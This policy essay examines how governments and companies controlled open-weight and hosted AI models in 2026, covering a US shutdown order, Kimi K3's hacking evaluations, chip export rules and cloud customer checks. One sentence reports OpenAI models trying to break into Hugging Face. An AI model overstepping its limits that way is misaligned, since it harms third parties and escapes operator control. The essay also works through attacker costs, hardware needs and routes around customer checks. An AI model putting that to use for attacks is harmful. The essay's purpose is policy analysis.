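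Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it unclear whether weights are speech but recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, indicates what those might be. The Supreme Court held that a censor must bear the burden of proof, act within a short fixed time and get a prompt decision from a court. Lutnick explained how Anthropic could apply for a licence, but his order ran "until further notice", and the House members still had to ask him what would persuade him to lift it. A similar order against a publisher of weights would be easy to challenge if a court decided that weights were speech.

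### Turning a model off and on again

The June order clearly succeeded as a test of control over a hosted model. Within hours of receiving a letter, Anthropic removed a model that it said hundreds of millions of people could use. It then changed the safeguards and turned the model back on, and every user got the new version.

The shutdown hurt defenders as well as ordinary customers. Organisations that had been using Mythos 5 to find flaws lost access to it for two weeks or more. More than 120 cybersecurity and technology professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called Washington's power to cut off access a "kill switch" and took it as a reason for Europe to secure its own AI. Open-weight models are attractive to foreign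 governments worried about losing access because the US government cannot turn them off.

Cody concludes from the reversal that such a restriction is hard to sustain while comparable capabilities are available elsewhere. That may have influenced the administration, but Lutnick gave a different reason. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes him referring to the bureau's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. By then, Anthropic had changed its safeguards and made its promises. The order therefore doesn't show whether the government would have kept restricting a hosted model with no close rivals.

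If the order was a mistake, the government corrected it in less than three weeks. If Anthropic had published Fable's weights on June 9, the government could have sent a letter three days later forcing the company to take down its own copy, and might have persuaded American hosting firms to stop offering the model. But people who had already downloaded the weights could have kept using them without the classifiers that Anthropic spent those weeks improving.

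## Kimi K3 and the responses in Washington and Beijing

The US government could make Anthropic switch off Fable because Anthropic ran the servers and had to obey American law. It had no such power over the Beijing company Moonshot AI, which made Kimi K3, the next model to alarm American officials. Moonshot announced K3 and offered it as a hosted model on July 16, 2026, about two weeks after Fable returned, then published the weights on July 27. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) cites independent measures that put K3 within one generation of the best American models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that K3 came close to those models at a fraction of the cost.

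Moonshot had commercial reasons to publish the model. Anyone can download K3, but the licence requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement with Moonshot. Sharma reports that the company's revenue from paid access through its own API had tripled by early September.

### What outsiders tested before the weights came out

During the eleven days when K3 was available only on servers, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested its hacking ability. CAISI (2026) published their preliminary results on July 23, four days before Moonshot released the weights.

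K3 did better than GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at hacking as of June, but much worse than the leading closed models. ExploitBench, the public test on which GPT-6 Astra later got a perfect score, uses 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs website code. Models earn credit for each stage of an attack, from triggering the flaw to taking control of the target, which lets the attacker run any code. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 24%. K3 never reached the last stage, while the most capable closed models reached it in an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

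The testers also had K3 attack a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines, which would take an expert roughly 20 hours to break into. The attack has 32 steps. On average, K3 completed 17, GLM-5.2 completed 11, and the leading American models completed 28.5. K3 finished the whole attack in one attempt out of ten. The testers concluded that it could attack a small, weakly defended network by itself if somebody told it to and gave it a way in. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

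In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulation of this kind. Less than four months later, anyone with enough hardware could download K3, which sometimes did the same. But Anthropic had been most worried about working attacks on browsers and operating systems, and K3 could not complete any on ExploitBench. K3 could therefore substitute for only part of what Anthropic had withheld, and not reliably.

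The results could understate or overstate K3's hacking ability. The way Moonshot hosted K3 limited which tests the institutes could run, and their estimate of its overall hacking ability relied on ExploitBench alone. They tested the model as Moonshot supplied it, whereas OpenAI had retrained gpt-oss to see what an attacker could get it to do. But the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real one would be harder to attack. The assessment also didn't cover biology, where a mistake about a downloadable model could do even more harm.

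Outside testing could do little to change the release, because Moonshot had already announced when it would publish the weights and neither institute could stop it. Four days was also very little time to act on the findings, whereas OpenAI's partners had months with GPT-2, a far weaker model. But hosting K3 first did let outsiders measure it before anyone could download it.

### How far open models trail closed ones

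If a company restricts a hosted model to give defenders a head start, the lag between closed models and the open-weight models that match them helps to show how long that head start might last. Shortly before the K3 weights came out, the UK's AISI published an estimate of this lag for hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI found the closed model that each open-weight model matched, then counted the months between their release dates.

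The institute gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged in difficulty from technically minded beginner to expert. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, from February, a lag of four months. On the 32-step network attack, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, a lag of nearly seven months. In most of 2025, the institute had measured lags of six to ten months.

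AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer test networks than short tasks. A model can also stall in a long attack either because it doesn't know how to do the next step or because it loses track of what it is doing. The testers made no special effort to maximize the open-weight models' performance, so they probably underestimated those models slightly.

Other researchers have since published estimates. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) put the gap near the top of the British range. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated a gap of only three months on December 3, using Artificial Analysis's general benchmark scores. BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, reported in August that another Epoch AI comparison put Chinese models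 about seven months behind leading American ones.

| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, for most of 2025 | Hacking, open and closed models | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, open and closed models | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, reported in August 2026 | General performance, Chinese and American models | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking, open and closed models | 6 to 7 months |
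| Raschka, December 2026 | General benchmarks, open and closed models | About 3 months |

Much of the difference comes from what the researchers measured. A model can be nearly level with its rivals on general benchmarks and still be poor at hacking, as K3 was on ExploitBench. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain K3's weakness there, though nobody has shown this. If Moonshot did train K3 on answers from American hosted models, there would have been less attack code to copy, because those models' safeguards block many requests for it.

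The date of each figure also matters, because one strong release can suddenly shorten the lag. AISI based its July figures on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, before it had tested K3 in the same way. By December the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro. Raschka's three-month figure therefore doesn't show that AISI was wrong in July, or that open models were only three months behind at hacking in December.

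Researchers also have to decide which closed models to compare with open ones. Raschka used the best closed models available to the public. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7 but did not make a model of that class generally available until June 9. An open-weight model that matched Mythos Preview in early October would be six months behind counting from the announcement, but four months behind counting from general availability. When companies hold back their best models, comparing only with public ones can make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are.

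How long open-weight models took to catch up in the past is a poor guide to how long they will take next time. A lag of four to seven months from April 7 would put an open-weight model with Mythos Preview's ability between early August and early November, but AISI cautions against such projections. GLM-5.2 had caught up with models from before April, when Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever recorded.

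The lag also doesn't account for price. At the developers' advertised rates, one long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with the DeepSeek model for the price of one with Claude. DeepSeek's model is weaker, but many cheap attempts can make up for some of the difference on tasks where failure has no consequences.

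### What officials, the industry and Anthropic wanted

American officials considered several ways to restrict Chinese models after the K3 announcement. According to Sharma, the administration was reportedly weighing whether to put Moonshot on the Entity List, a trade blacklist that would restrict what the company could import, and whether to make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were also possible.

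Officials objected both to what the Chinese models could do and to how companies had built them. The US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, called Chinese distillation a form of intellectual property theft. Bessent said Chinese models should meet the same standards as American ones. But Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* notes that the government had not yet written detailed safety standards for American models, so Bessent's test had little content. The officials' stake was partly economic, because if the accusations were true, Chinese companies were using American models to build cheap competitors.

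Technology companies responded on July 24 with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), hosted on Microsoft's website and signed by more than 230 companies and organisations. The signatories argued that open weights let businesses and universities use advanced AI without training a model or paying top prices, and protect customers from depending on one supplier. On safety, they argued that defenders need models as good as the attackers' and that many outside researchers can find flaws a single company would miss. They added that closed models can fail too, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

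The signatories accepted that nobody can recall published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. They still opposed a ban and asked for protections against "real and demonstrated harms". They defended distillation as an ordinary technique and wanted the government to deal with unlawful copying through targeted laws and contracts.

Many of the signatories benefit commercially from open weights. Nvidia, AMD and Intel sell chips that run open-weight models, Microsoft and Amazon rent out computing power, and companies such as Together AI and Fireworks AI host other developers' models. Dozens of start-ups on the list would pay more for AI if they had to buy it from a few closed providers. Google and OpenAI are a partial exception, because K3 competes with the hosted models they sell. They did not sign until the weekend after the letter came out. OpenAI also has its own open-weight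 model, and a spokesperson told Axios that progress in Chinese models was not an argument against openness.

Anthropic did not sign. David Sacks, an AI adviser to the White House, was among those who accused it of using safety to protect its closed models from competition. Amodei replied in a statement on July 27, the day Moonshot published the K3 weights. In it, Anthropic denied ever calling for a ban and described open-weight models without dangerous capabilities as a public good. Amodei wrote that banning American companies from using Chinese models would shield companies like his from competition but would not stop criminals, because they are unlikely to be operating as legitimate American businesses.

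Amodei's main fear was that an authoritarian government would build more powerful models than the United States and use them for military superiority or repression. That danger does not depend on whether the weights are public, since a government could train such a model in secret. His second fear was that people would use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and he thought open weights could carry more of this risk than hosted models.

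He asked the United States for three policies instead of a ban: keeping powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China, stopping large-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. The restrictions on chips and distillation would also help Anthropic commercially by slowing some of its cheapest competitors, though the tests would apply to Anthropic's own models too.

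Neither Anthropic nor the signatories wanted a ban, and both thought the law should deal with improper distillation. They disagreed about whether open weights make the world safer. The letter claims that they do but contains no test results. An incident from the same month gives the claim some support. The Decoder reports that OpenAI models tried to break into Hugging Face, a company that distributes open-weight models, and that Hugging Face used such models to help fend them off. This shows that open models can help a capable defender, but not that they help defenders more than attackers. Amodei wanted to settle the question by testing each model before release.

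The signatories also praised rigorous evaluation, but they didn't ask the government to require it before release. Waiting for demonstrated harm is riskier with open weights because nobody can recall them after release, so on this point Amodei's position suits them better, whatever Anthropic stands to gain. The signatories' strongest reply is that most open models don't need such tests, and Amodei agreed by exempting the less capable ones.

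### Washington after July

When Sharma published her essay on September 3, officials were still weighing sanctions, the Entity List and liability for hosting companies. The restrictions Congress had passed covered what the government itself bought or used. For example, the annual defence bill of December 2025 gave the Pentagon 30 days to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems. Sharma doubts that a ban on downloading weights would be lawful.

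Five days later, three US security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, as The Next Web reported. Such an advisory can prompt American companies to guard their models more closely, but it doesn't affect weights that people have already downloaded. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), Reuters reported that one American official considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

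The Commerce Department took two steps in November, the remote-access rule and the formal end of the AI Diffusion Rule, but neither restricted open models. Moonshot kept publishing models, and by December its Kimi K3.1 Pro was the strongest open-weight model in Raschka's comparison.

### Why Beijing has allowed open releases

Webster (2026) writes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the Chinese government can stop Chinese companies from publishing weights. He infers that officials did not see an unacceptable risk in DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3. That is probably right, though inaction could also mean that they had not decided.

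Open weights help China by putting its technology into products around the world, attracting investors and talent to its start-ups, and undercutting the high prices of American hosted models. They also help it cope with the shortage of advanced chips that American export controls have caused. A company with too few chips struggles to serve its customers while training its next model, but if it publishes the weights, other people can run the model on their own hardware. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* adds that developers around the world then improve the model, which makes up for some of the computing power that China lacks.

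According to BOFIT, profitability in China's AI industry is weak because free models rely largely on future income. Alibaba, for instance, gives away its Qwen models partly to attract customers to its cloud service. Sharma compares this strategy with China's subsidised sales of telephone networks to poorer countries. In her view, a country that builds on Chinese models can always keep the weights it already has, but it depends on the next release, which China could withhold.

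The Chinese government had begun to consider limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models before K3 appeared. Reuters reported in early July that the Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI to discuss such limits, according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026). One option was to bar public release of the models altogether. OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips* describes a narrower proposal from the same talks, under which foreigners could no longer download the weights of Chinese models but could still use the models as a service.

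On July 17, the day after Moonshot announced K3, China's leader, Xi Jinping, spoke in Shanghai in favour of "open source and openness". Some observers took this as a promise that the releases would continue. Webster points out that Xi also called for security and "controllability", and for better measures against loss of control. He thinks a growing cyber threat to China's own interests could lead Beijing to restrict open weights, but he doubts that fear of dissidents would, because the state already checks identities and watches what people post online.

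### What the October draft covers

On October 16, China's Commerce Ministry (MOFCOM) and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's list of prohibited and restricted exports. MOFCOM's *Announcement No. 48* (2026) says 23 of them concern AI, including large models, agents and computing clusters. The ministries took public comments until November 15.

Companies may not export prohibited technologies, but they can export restricted ones with a licence. China's proposed prohibitions include technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code. They also include core technology from large models trained on sensitive national data, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The restricted list includes AI-assisted discovery of software flaws. Caixin (2026) reports that it also includes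 AI models with more than two trillion parameters.

The draft controls don't cover technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers, so they would not require Moonshot to withdraw K3. Publishing a new model could need a licence, but Xie and Huang (2026), of the state news agency Xinhua, quote a Commerce Ministry spokesperson as saying that companies that open-source AI technology would get one automatically. In most cases, the spokesperson said, they could export as soon as they had reported the release.

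| What a Chinese company does with a restricted model | Treatment under the proposed rules |
|---|---|
| Leaves already published weights online | Outside the controls |
| Publishes the weights for the first time | Automatic licence |
| Runs the model on its own cloud servers abroad | Automatic licence possible if the risk is controllable |
| Installs the model locally abroad in other cases | Ordinary export licence |
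| Offers it through an API, app or website | Outside the controls |
| Puts a lightweight version on users' devices | Outside the controls |

The draft covers open weights but barely restricts them. A company would automatically get a licence to release a large model publicly, but could face a full licence review if it sent the same model privately to one foreign customer. This makes more sense if the government also wants to stop foreign companies from buying Chinese technology for themselves, while keeping the prestige and influence that open releases bring. Keeping dangerous capabilities from spreading would not explain the difference on its own, because the foreign customer could also get the public release.

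A two-trillion-parameter limit also restricts models by size rather than by dangerous capability. Size is easy to check before release, but a smaller model can be better at hacking than a larger one. Meta's Muse Spark Open, with 816 billion parameters, would fall below the limit if a Chinese company had made it. iFeng (2026), a Chinese news site, quotes the spokesperson as saying that the ministries will remove technologies from the list once they are no longer advanced. That policy suits a government protecting a technological lead, but as a safety rule it would have the same weakness as scrutiny based on distance from the frontier.

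The items on hacking come closer to a capability threshold. The government says attackers could use AI-driven malicious code against critical infrastructure, and that such code could threaten everyone's security if terrorists or other hostile groups obtained it. But the item concerns technology for generating this code, and a general model like K3 can also write attack code on request. If officials treated every capable general model as prohibited technology, the promise of automatic licences would have little effect. Developers could still release the most capable general models with open weights if officials applied the item only to specialised tools.

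One part of the policy, a registration rule, took effect immediately. Until the final list comes into force, companies must register with the Commerce Ministry before exporting any of the technologies proposed for it, naming the recipient and describing the technology, its purpose and the expected price. On October 23 the AI company MiniMax announced that it had registered several recent and forthcoming models for open-source release and use abroad, according to Yicai (2026), a Chinese financial news outlet. The rule therefore affects open weights in practice, and the ministry can learn about some releases in advance.

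CNAS saw the draft as a possible shift away from China's long support for open-weight models. That overstates what the rules do, since the licences are automatic, but it is a reasonable warning about what the government could do next. Under the draft, companies would have to report their releases and hold a licence, so officials could slow or stop publication by no longer granting licences automatically. American export law has no comparable step for open releases.

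### Whether one country's restraint is futile

K3 seems to support a common argument against restricting open weights in the United States. If American companies withhold their weights and Chinese companies publish theirs, attackers will download the Chinese model, and Americans will have given up the benefits of openness for nothing. The argument depends on whether the Chinese model is an adequate substitute, when it arrives, and whether the Chinese government will keep allowing such releases.

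The argument is currently strong for the best downloadable model in general use. Raschka estimated that, as of December 3, the leading Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind the closed frontier and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. The strongest open-weight model would still have been available if every American developer had stopped publishing weights, but the best remaining one might have been about three months further behind if Chinese developers had stopped. Restraint therefore matters more when it comes from the country with the strongest open models.

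The argument is weaker for a company whose closed model is far ahead of any downloadable model. Mythos Preview was such a model in April, and even in late July K3 could not match the leading closed models at building full browser exploits. Publishing the Mythos weights in April would have given attackers a capability they still could not get from Moonshot three months later. Withholding the weights gained less time against attacks on small, poorly protected networks.

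Withholding a model can also slow the development of foreign substitutes, because it deprives Chinese companies of outputs they could use for distillation. If the weights were published, those companies could query the model without limit on their own machines, where no provider would detect it. American officials believe Chinese companies depend heavily on distillation. If they depend on it only a little, the benefit of withholding is small.

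One country's restraint can delay the first release even when several countries are likely to publish similar models. Commey treats each way of getting a substitute as a separate chance and adds the chances together. Suppose American and Chinese developers would each publish a model with a certain dangerous ability after six months on average, at random and independently of each other. If both publish, the average wait for the first release is three months. If the Americans stop, it rises to six. The benefit disappears if the Chinese model always comes first, as was roughly the case in December.

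China's policy could also change. The October draft shows that its government worries about AI-assisted hacking and is preparing a way to control exports, though for now it would license open releases automatically. Chinese officials could also use the futility argument, since holding back Moonshot's next model would achieve less if Meta or Amazon published an equally capable one. If both governments reason this way, each will treat releases from the other country as a reason to permit its own, even at a level of danger that neither would have chosen alone.

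Amodei accepts that mandatory testing would have to be global to work, so China would have to take part. He thinks limited cooperation against AI-made biological weapons may be possible because a pandemic would threaten China too. The Commerce Ministry's spokesperson also called for talks with other countries about the spread of AI technology and loss of control. Until there is an agreement, an American rule could bind American developers and companies that host foreign models in the United States, but a Chinese developer could still publish its weights from China.

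## The chips and cloud services needed to run a downloadable model

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 from China, where American law could not stop the release. But a model of K3's size needs at least eight of the largest specialised chips to run well. American companies design most of these chips, so the US government can influence who gets them even after the weights are public.

### How many accelerators a copy needs

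For a model to run at full speed, its weights have to fit in fast memory. The space they take depends on the number of parameters and the precision, which is the number of bits used to store each one. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits (half a byte) each. Many data-centre accelerators have 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would need 18 of them at 4 bits, or 35 at 8 bits.

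The model card for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* lists the published precision as 4 bits. The files total about 1.56 terabytes, somewhat more than 4 bits per parameter would require, partly because Moonshot left some parts of the model uncompressed, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis.

| Model and precision | Size of the weights | 80-gigabyte accelerators filled |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b at 4 bits | About 60 gigabytes | 1 |
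| Kimi K3, all at 4 bits | 1.4 terabytes | 18 |
| Kimi K3 as published | 1.56 terabytes | 20 |
| Kimi K3, all at 8 bits | 2.8 terabytes | 35 |

The model also needs memory for the text it is processing. On Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page, a user described running K3 on 16 of Nvidia's H200 chips, which have 141 gigabytes each. The memory left after loading the weights could hold about 309,000 tokens of text, less than a third of what K3 can handle at once. Newer chips have more memory, so fewer are needed. The installation guide in *Kimi K3*, from the makers of vLLM, a popular program for running models, gives a minimum of eight Nvidia GB300s or eight of AMD's comparable chips.

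Moonshot recommends running K3 on at least 64 accelerators. According to the cloud company Hyperstack, this is for efficiency, since K3 runs better when many chips share very fast connections. That efficiency matters to a company serving thousands of customers, but an attacker who wants one private copy can ignore the recommendation.

Some people are trying to run these models on much less hardware. K3 is a "mixture of experts", a model divided into many sections that uses only a few at a time. It has 896 sections and uses 16 for each token, so each token requires only about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters. All the sections must still be available, because the next token may need different ones. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports that another model of this type stores 706 gibibytes of weights but reads only 47 for each step.

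A proposal on Hugging Face, *Hosting 3T-Class MoEs (Kimi K3) on Recycled Hardware*, would keep most of K3 in the ordinary memory of a second-hand server and add a graphics chip to help. K3 has to read at least 52 gigabytes per token, and the server's memory can deliver at most about 410 gigabytes a second, which limits output to about eight tokens a second. In practice it would be slower, especially with long inputs. That speed would be a serious hindrance for a hacking agent that has to read page after page of program output, but tolerable for somebody with a few questions about chemistry.

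### Training, running and attacking at scale

Training a model takes far more computing than running it. Meta's Llama 2 models took 3.3 million chip-hours to train, which would take 16 chips more than 23 years. People who download a model do not have to train it, so limits on large training runs do little to stop them from using weights that are already public.

In the Hugging Face report, K3 produced 16.8 tokens a second on the 16 chips with one user. With 54 requests at once, it produced about 147 tokens a second in total, almost nine times as many, though each request ran more slowly.

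Suppose a cyberattack requires the model to write a million tokens. On those chips, a single attack would take about 16.5 hours, and 54 attacks run side by side would take a little over four days. If each chip rents for $3 an hour, the single attack would cost about $790 and the 54 would cost about $4,900, or $91 each. Running 5,400 attacks in the same time would require 1,600 chips and nearly half a million dollars. These figures are rough because the user tested short prompts, and models slow down as the text grows longer. Newer chips, however, are faster than the H200.

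Scarce hardware therefore protects better against mass attacks than against a single attack, and hardly at all where a short answer could do the damage. At the speed the user measured, K3 could write 10,000 tokens about a pathogen in ten minutes. Someone who needs only that could rent the chips for an hour, or buy the answer from a hosting company for a tiny fraction of the price.

The hardware also affects when users can start using a released model. Commey dates effective access to a model like K3 from when a user has both the weights and everything else needed to run them. A laboratory that downloaded K3 in July but had to wait until October for chips could not use the model before October unless it paid a hosting company to run it.

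### Who has the hardware

Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, collects figures on where the world's AI computing is. By 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the performance of the large accelerator clusters that Epoch AI tracked, and China had about 15%. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins had earlier found that only 30 countries had cloud regions (groups of data centres from which providers rent out computing) that offered accelerators. The United States and China together had 49 of these regions, and the rest of the world had 52.

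The supply of new chips is even more concentrated. According to Gomes, essentially one company, Nvidia, designs them and one, Taiwan's TSMC, makes them. Buyers have some choice, since vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) reports that K3 ran on AMD's chips as well as Nvidia's on the day Moonshot published the weights. But AMD is also American, so switching to its chips does not avoid US export law.

Many users pay a company to run the model for them instead of using their own chips. One such host is the chip supplier NVIDIA (2026), which has offered K3 as a trial service since August. Moonshot requires hosts with more than $20 million in annual revenue to sign a separate agreement, according to the cloud company Thunder Compute. A developer could use such an agreement to require hosts to screen for dangerous requests, but it would not cover smaller hosts, and criminals would run the model without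 seeking a licence.

### The November 2026 rule

In November the Commerce Department tried to use this concentration against foreign companies that rent chips they are not allowed to buy. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) had confirmed in its May guidance that a company headquartered in China needed a licence to obtain advanced American chips anywhere in the world. But the company could rent the same chips in somebody else's data centre in Malaysia. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* traces this gap to the bureau's view that remote access is not an export.

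The new rule took effect on November 19. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a company now needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer the chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies headquartered in, or with an ultimate parent company in, Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. More than 20 countries are under embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

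"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. An earlier rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), puts the H200 below 21,000 units. A data centre could therefore provide at least 571 H200s to such customers without exceeding that threshold. Those chips could run 35 copies of K3, at 16 chips per copy.

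The bureau counts linked data centres as one if they share work and data as a single system. A new use for chips can also require a licence, even if the chips have not moved. For example, a data centre in Thailand might buy 2,000 chips for local banks and a year later rent most of them to a Chinese AI company. Data centres that were already serving such customers above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

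The rule requires "robust due diligence" on customers, including their direct and indirect owners (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). Overseas data centres that serve companies from the listed countries must identify the end users (ABC News, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, 2026). The bureau also required licences for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it saw a higher risk of diversion, but exempted most sales there to companies headquartered in the United States.

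The case of Megaspeed shows how hard such checks can be. This Singapore company rents out chips in South-East Asian data centres to Chinese customers, and the American authorities suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. According to the government, the Commerce Department began investigating in 2024, asked Nvidia for records in May 2025 and carried out inspections with the Singapore police the next month. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed that June. The criminal investigation was still open in November 2026. Johnson cites reports that Megaspeed's deals with Nvidia were worth $12 billion. Ownership and diversion are hard to establish even for one of the largest buyers in the region, so a small customer using a false name should be able to evade the checks easily.

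The rule leaves large gaps for a government worried about open-weight models. It targets the training of advanced models, so it does not depend on which model a customer runs or for what purpose. Customers from countries that are not on the list can rent as much computing power as they like. The licence requirement depends on an export or a transfer abroad, so it does not seem to cover chips that have always been in the United States. It also does not cover chips made without controlled American technology. The same document abolished the export category for model weights, which was left over from the AI Diffusion Rule.

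These are not drafting errors. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the rule aims to bring remote access into line with the existing controls on shipping chips. The rule may slow the next Kimi model by making it harder for Moonshot to rent chips for training, but it does not restrict people who use the current one.

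### Could customer checks limit misuse?

A government could use the same method for a different purpose and require cloud providers to check every large customer, regardless of nationality. The January rule already does part of this. Anyone applying to sell H200-class chips to China under its more lenient procedure must name the remote users in China and seven other places, and show that the buyer will screen its own customers.

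How much a check could achieve depends on how the customer runs the model.

| How somebody runs an open-weight model | Who could check | What the checker can normally see |
|---|---|---|
| Through a hosting company's API | The hosting company | The customer, the model and the requests |
| On rented accelerators | The cloud provider | The customer, the payments and the number of chips |
| On purchased accelerators | The seller, when it sells them | The buyer and the delivery address |
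| On an ordinary computer | Nobody | Nothing |

A hosting company can screen requests and close accounts, as Anthropic and OpenAI do, even if another company made the model. If the government required all hosts of the most capable open-weight models to do this, casual attackers would lose the cheapest and easiest way to use K3. That would be a gain because many people who can send questions to a hosted copy of K3 would be unable to install it on 16 chips themselves.

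Cloud providers that rent out bare accelerators see much less. They might guess from memory use and network traffic that a customer is running a very large model, but not whether the customer is using it to find flaws in its own software or someone else's. They could inspect the servers more often, but businesses rent private servers partly to keep hospital records or trade secrets from the provider. So the check has to rely mainly on who the customers are and how many chips they want.

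Choosing that number is hard. The November limit of several hundred chips makes sense for training, but an attacker can run K3 on 16. A limit of 16 would catch a private copy of K3, but it would also make many ordinary businesses prove who they are and who owns them. It would still miss gpt-oss-120b, which needs one chip. A single copy of K3 runs badly when its chips are far apart, so an attacker can't easily get around the limit by renting one chip from each of 16 companies. But somebody who wants ten copies could rent the chips for each from a different provider and never look like a large customer.

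A thief can also use an account that has already passed the check. If an attacker steals a university physics department's password, the provider sees a respectable customer with a good reason to rent accelerators. Providers that watch for sudden changes, such as a small accountancy firm renting 16 H200s overnight, may stop the attack within hours. The account's owner will also eventually notice the bill. Such detection does more to limit a campaign lasting weeks than to limit a single conversation about a pathogen.

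Attackers can also go to a provider in a country that does not require checks. The United States could make checks a condition of selling chips to such providers, as it has now done for Chinese customers, but then an agency that needed years to investigate Megaspeed would have to police thousands of small rentals abroad. The checks would not cover smuggled chips. Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s in about eight months before American prosecutors broke it up in 2025. At an assumed $30,000 a chip, that would be more than 5,000 chips, enough to run at least 250 copies of K3.

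### Compression, smaller models and falling costs

Even perfect checks on accelerators would matter less if the same capability ran on cheaper equipment. Compression can make this possible by storing each weight in fewer bits. For another large model, described in the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), going from 8 bits to 4 for most weights cut the minimum memory from 646 to 370 gigabytes, while the model kept 99% of its average score on 11 tests. It lost more in mathematics, about 2.5 points on each of two tests.

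K3 already comes at 4 bits, so its users already have this saving. Halving the size again would reduce the weights to about 0.7 terabytes, which would fit on nine 80-gigabyte accelerators, but models perform much worse at 2 bits. *KronQ* (2026) presents a new compression method and tests it on the smallest Llama 2 model. The average score was 65.9 at 4 bits, 63.5 at 3 bits and 52.0 at 2 bits, and the 2-bit score was the best of any method compared at that size. Llama 2 is old and small, and a model hundreds of times its size may tolerate compression better.

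Small losses in accuracy may matter more in hacking than in a quiz, because mistakes accumulate over a long attack. In an attack with 32 steps, like the one in the British tests, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time and can't recover from errors would succeed 72% of the time. At 97% per step, it would succeed 38% of the time. Real agents can often try again, so the drop in success would be smaller, but a compressed model that looks nearly as good on short questions could still be noticeably worse at breaking into a network.

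Smaller models are a more serious problem for anyone relying on chip scarcity as a barrier. A developer can use K3's answers to train a model a fraction of its size. The K2-Horizon developers publish their models in formats for hardware ranging from multi-accelerator servers to laptops. Gomes points to Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family, which appeared in February 2026 with compressed versions for home use, and to free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio that make them easy to run. None of this shows that a laptop model can do what K3 does, but the hardware barrier lasts only as long as the dangerous ability needs a big model, and developers of all kinds are working, for legitimate reasons, to make models smaller.

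Costs are also falling quickly. Gomes quotes Stanford's AI Index, which found that the price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Hardware became about 30% cheaper each year over the same period, which alone would roughly halve the price in two years, so better models and software must account for most of the fall. A government that controls chips can slow the spread of hardware, but it has little influence over improvements in models and software.

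A rule based on what K3 now needs to run would therefore go out of date, perhaps within a year or two, but it could still be useful. If a browser maker needs three months to fix the flaws that a new model can find, keeping most attackers from running the model for six months gives it enough time. A six-month delay would be much less useful in biology.

### A point of control, or a few companies in charge

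Supporters of controlling chips argue that chips are easier to restrict than weights, because anyone can copy a file, but a chip can only be in one place and few factories can make one. Gomes quotes Sastry and colleagues, who call computing power "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". Once weights are public, chip controls apply to a few suppliers, whereas every other control has to apply to millions of possible users.

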